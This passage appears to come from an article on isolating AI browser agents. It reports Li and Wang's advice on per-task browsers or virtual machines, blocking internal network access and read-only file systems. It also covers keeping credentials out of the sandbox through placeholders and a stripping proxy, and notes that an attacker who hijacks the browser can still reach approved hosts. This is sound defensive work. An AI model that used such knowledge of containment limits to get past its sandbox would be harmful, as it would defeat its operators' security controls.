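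Li and Wang recommend a new browser for each task, or at least separate ones for different users. They would give the browser access to the internet but not to the company's internal network, and have the security team confirm this by trying to reach internal services from inside the container. They also recommend a read-only file system with temporary folders kept only in memory. Starting a new browser for each task takes longer and uses more memory than sharing one, but an attacker who takes over the browser loses it when the task ends. A virtual machine for each task also keeps a kernel flaw from exposing other users on the same host.

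Credentials should stay outside these machines. *Tracekit Box* uses placeholders for them, similar to Claude Code's experimental setting, and its proxy also removes the real credential from any response that repeats it. An attacker can still send requests to approved hosts while the task runs. A shared service that logs in to shops for its users therefore needs the same account limits as a single user's browser. It also has to keep each user's session out of other users' tasks.
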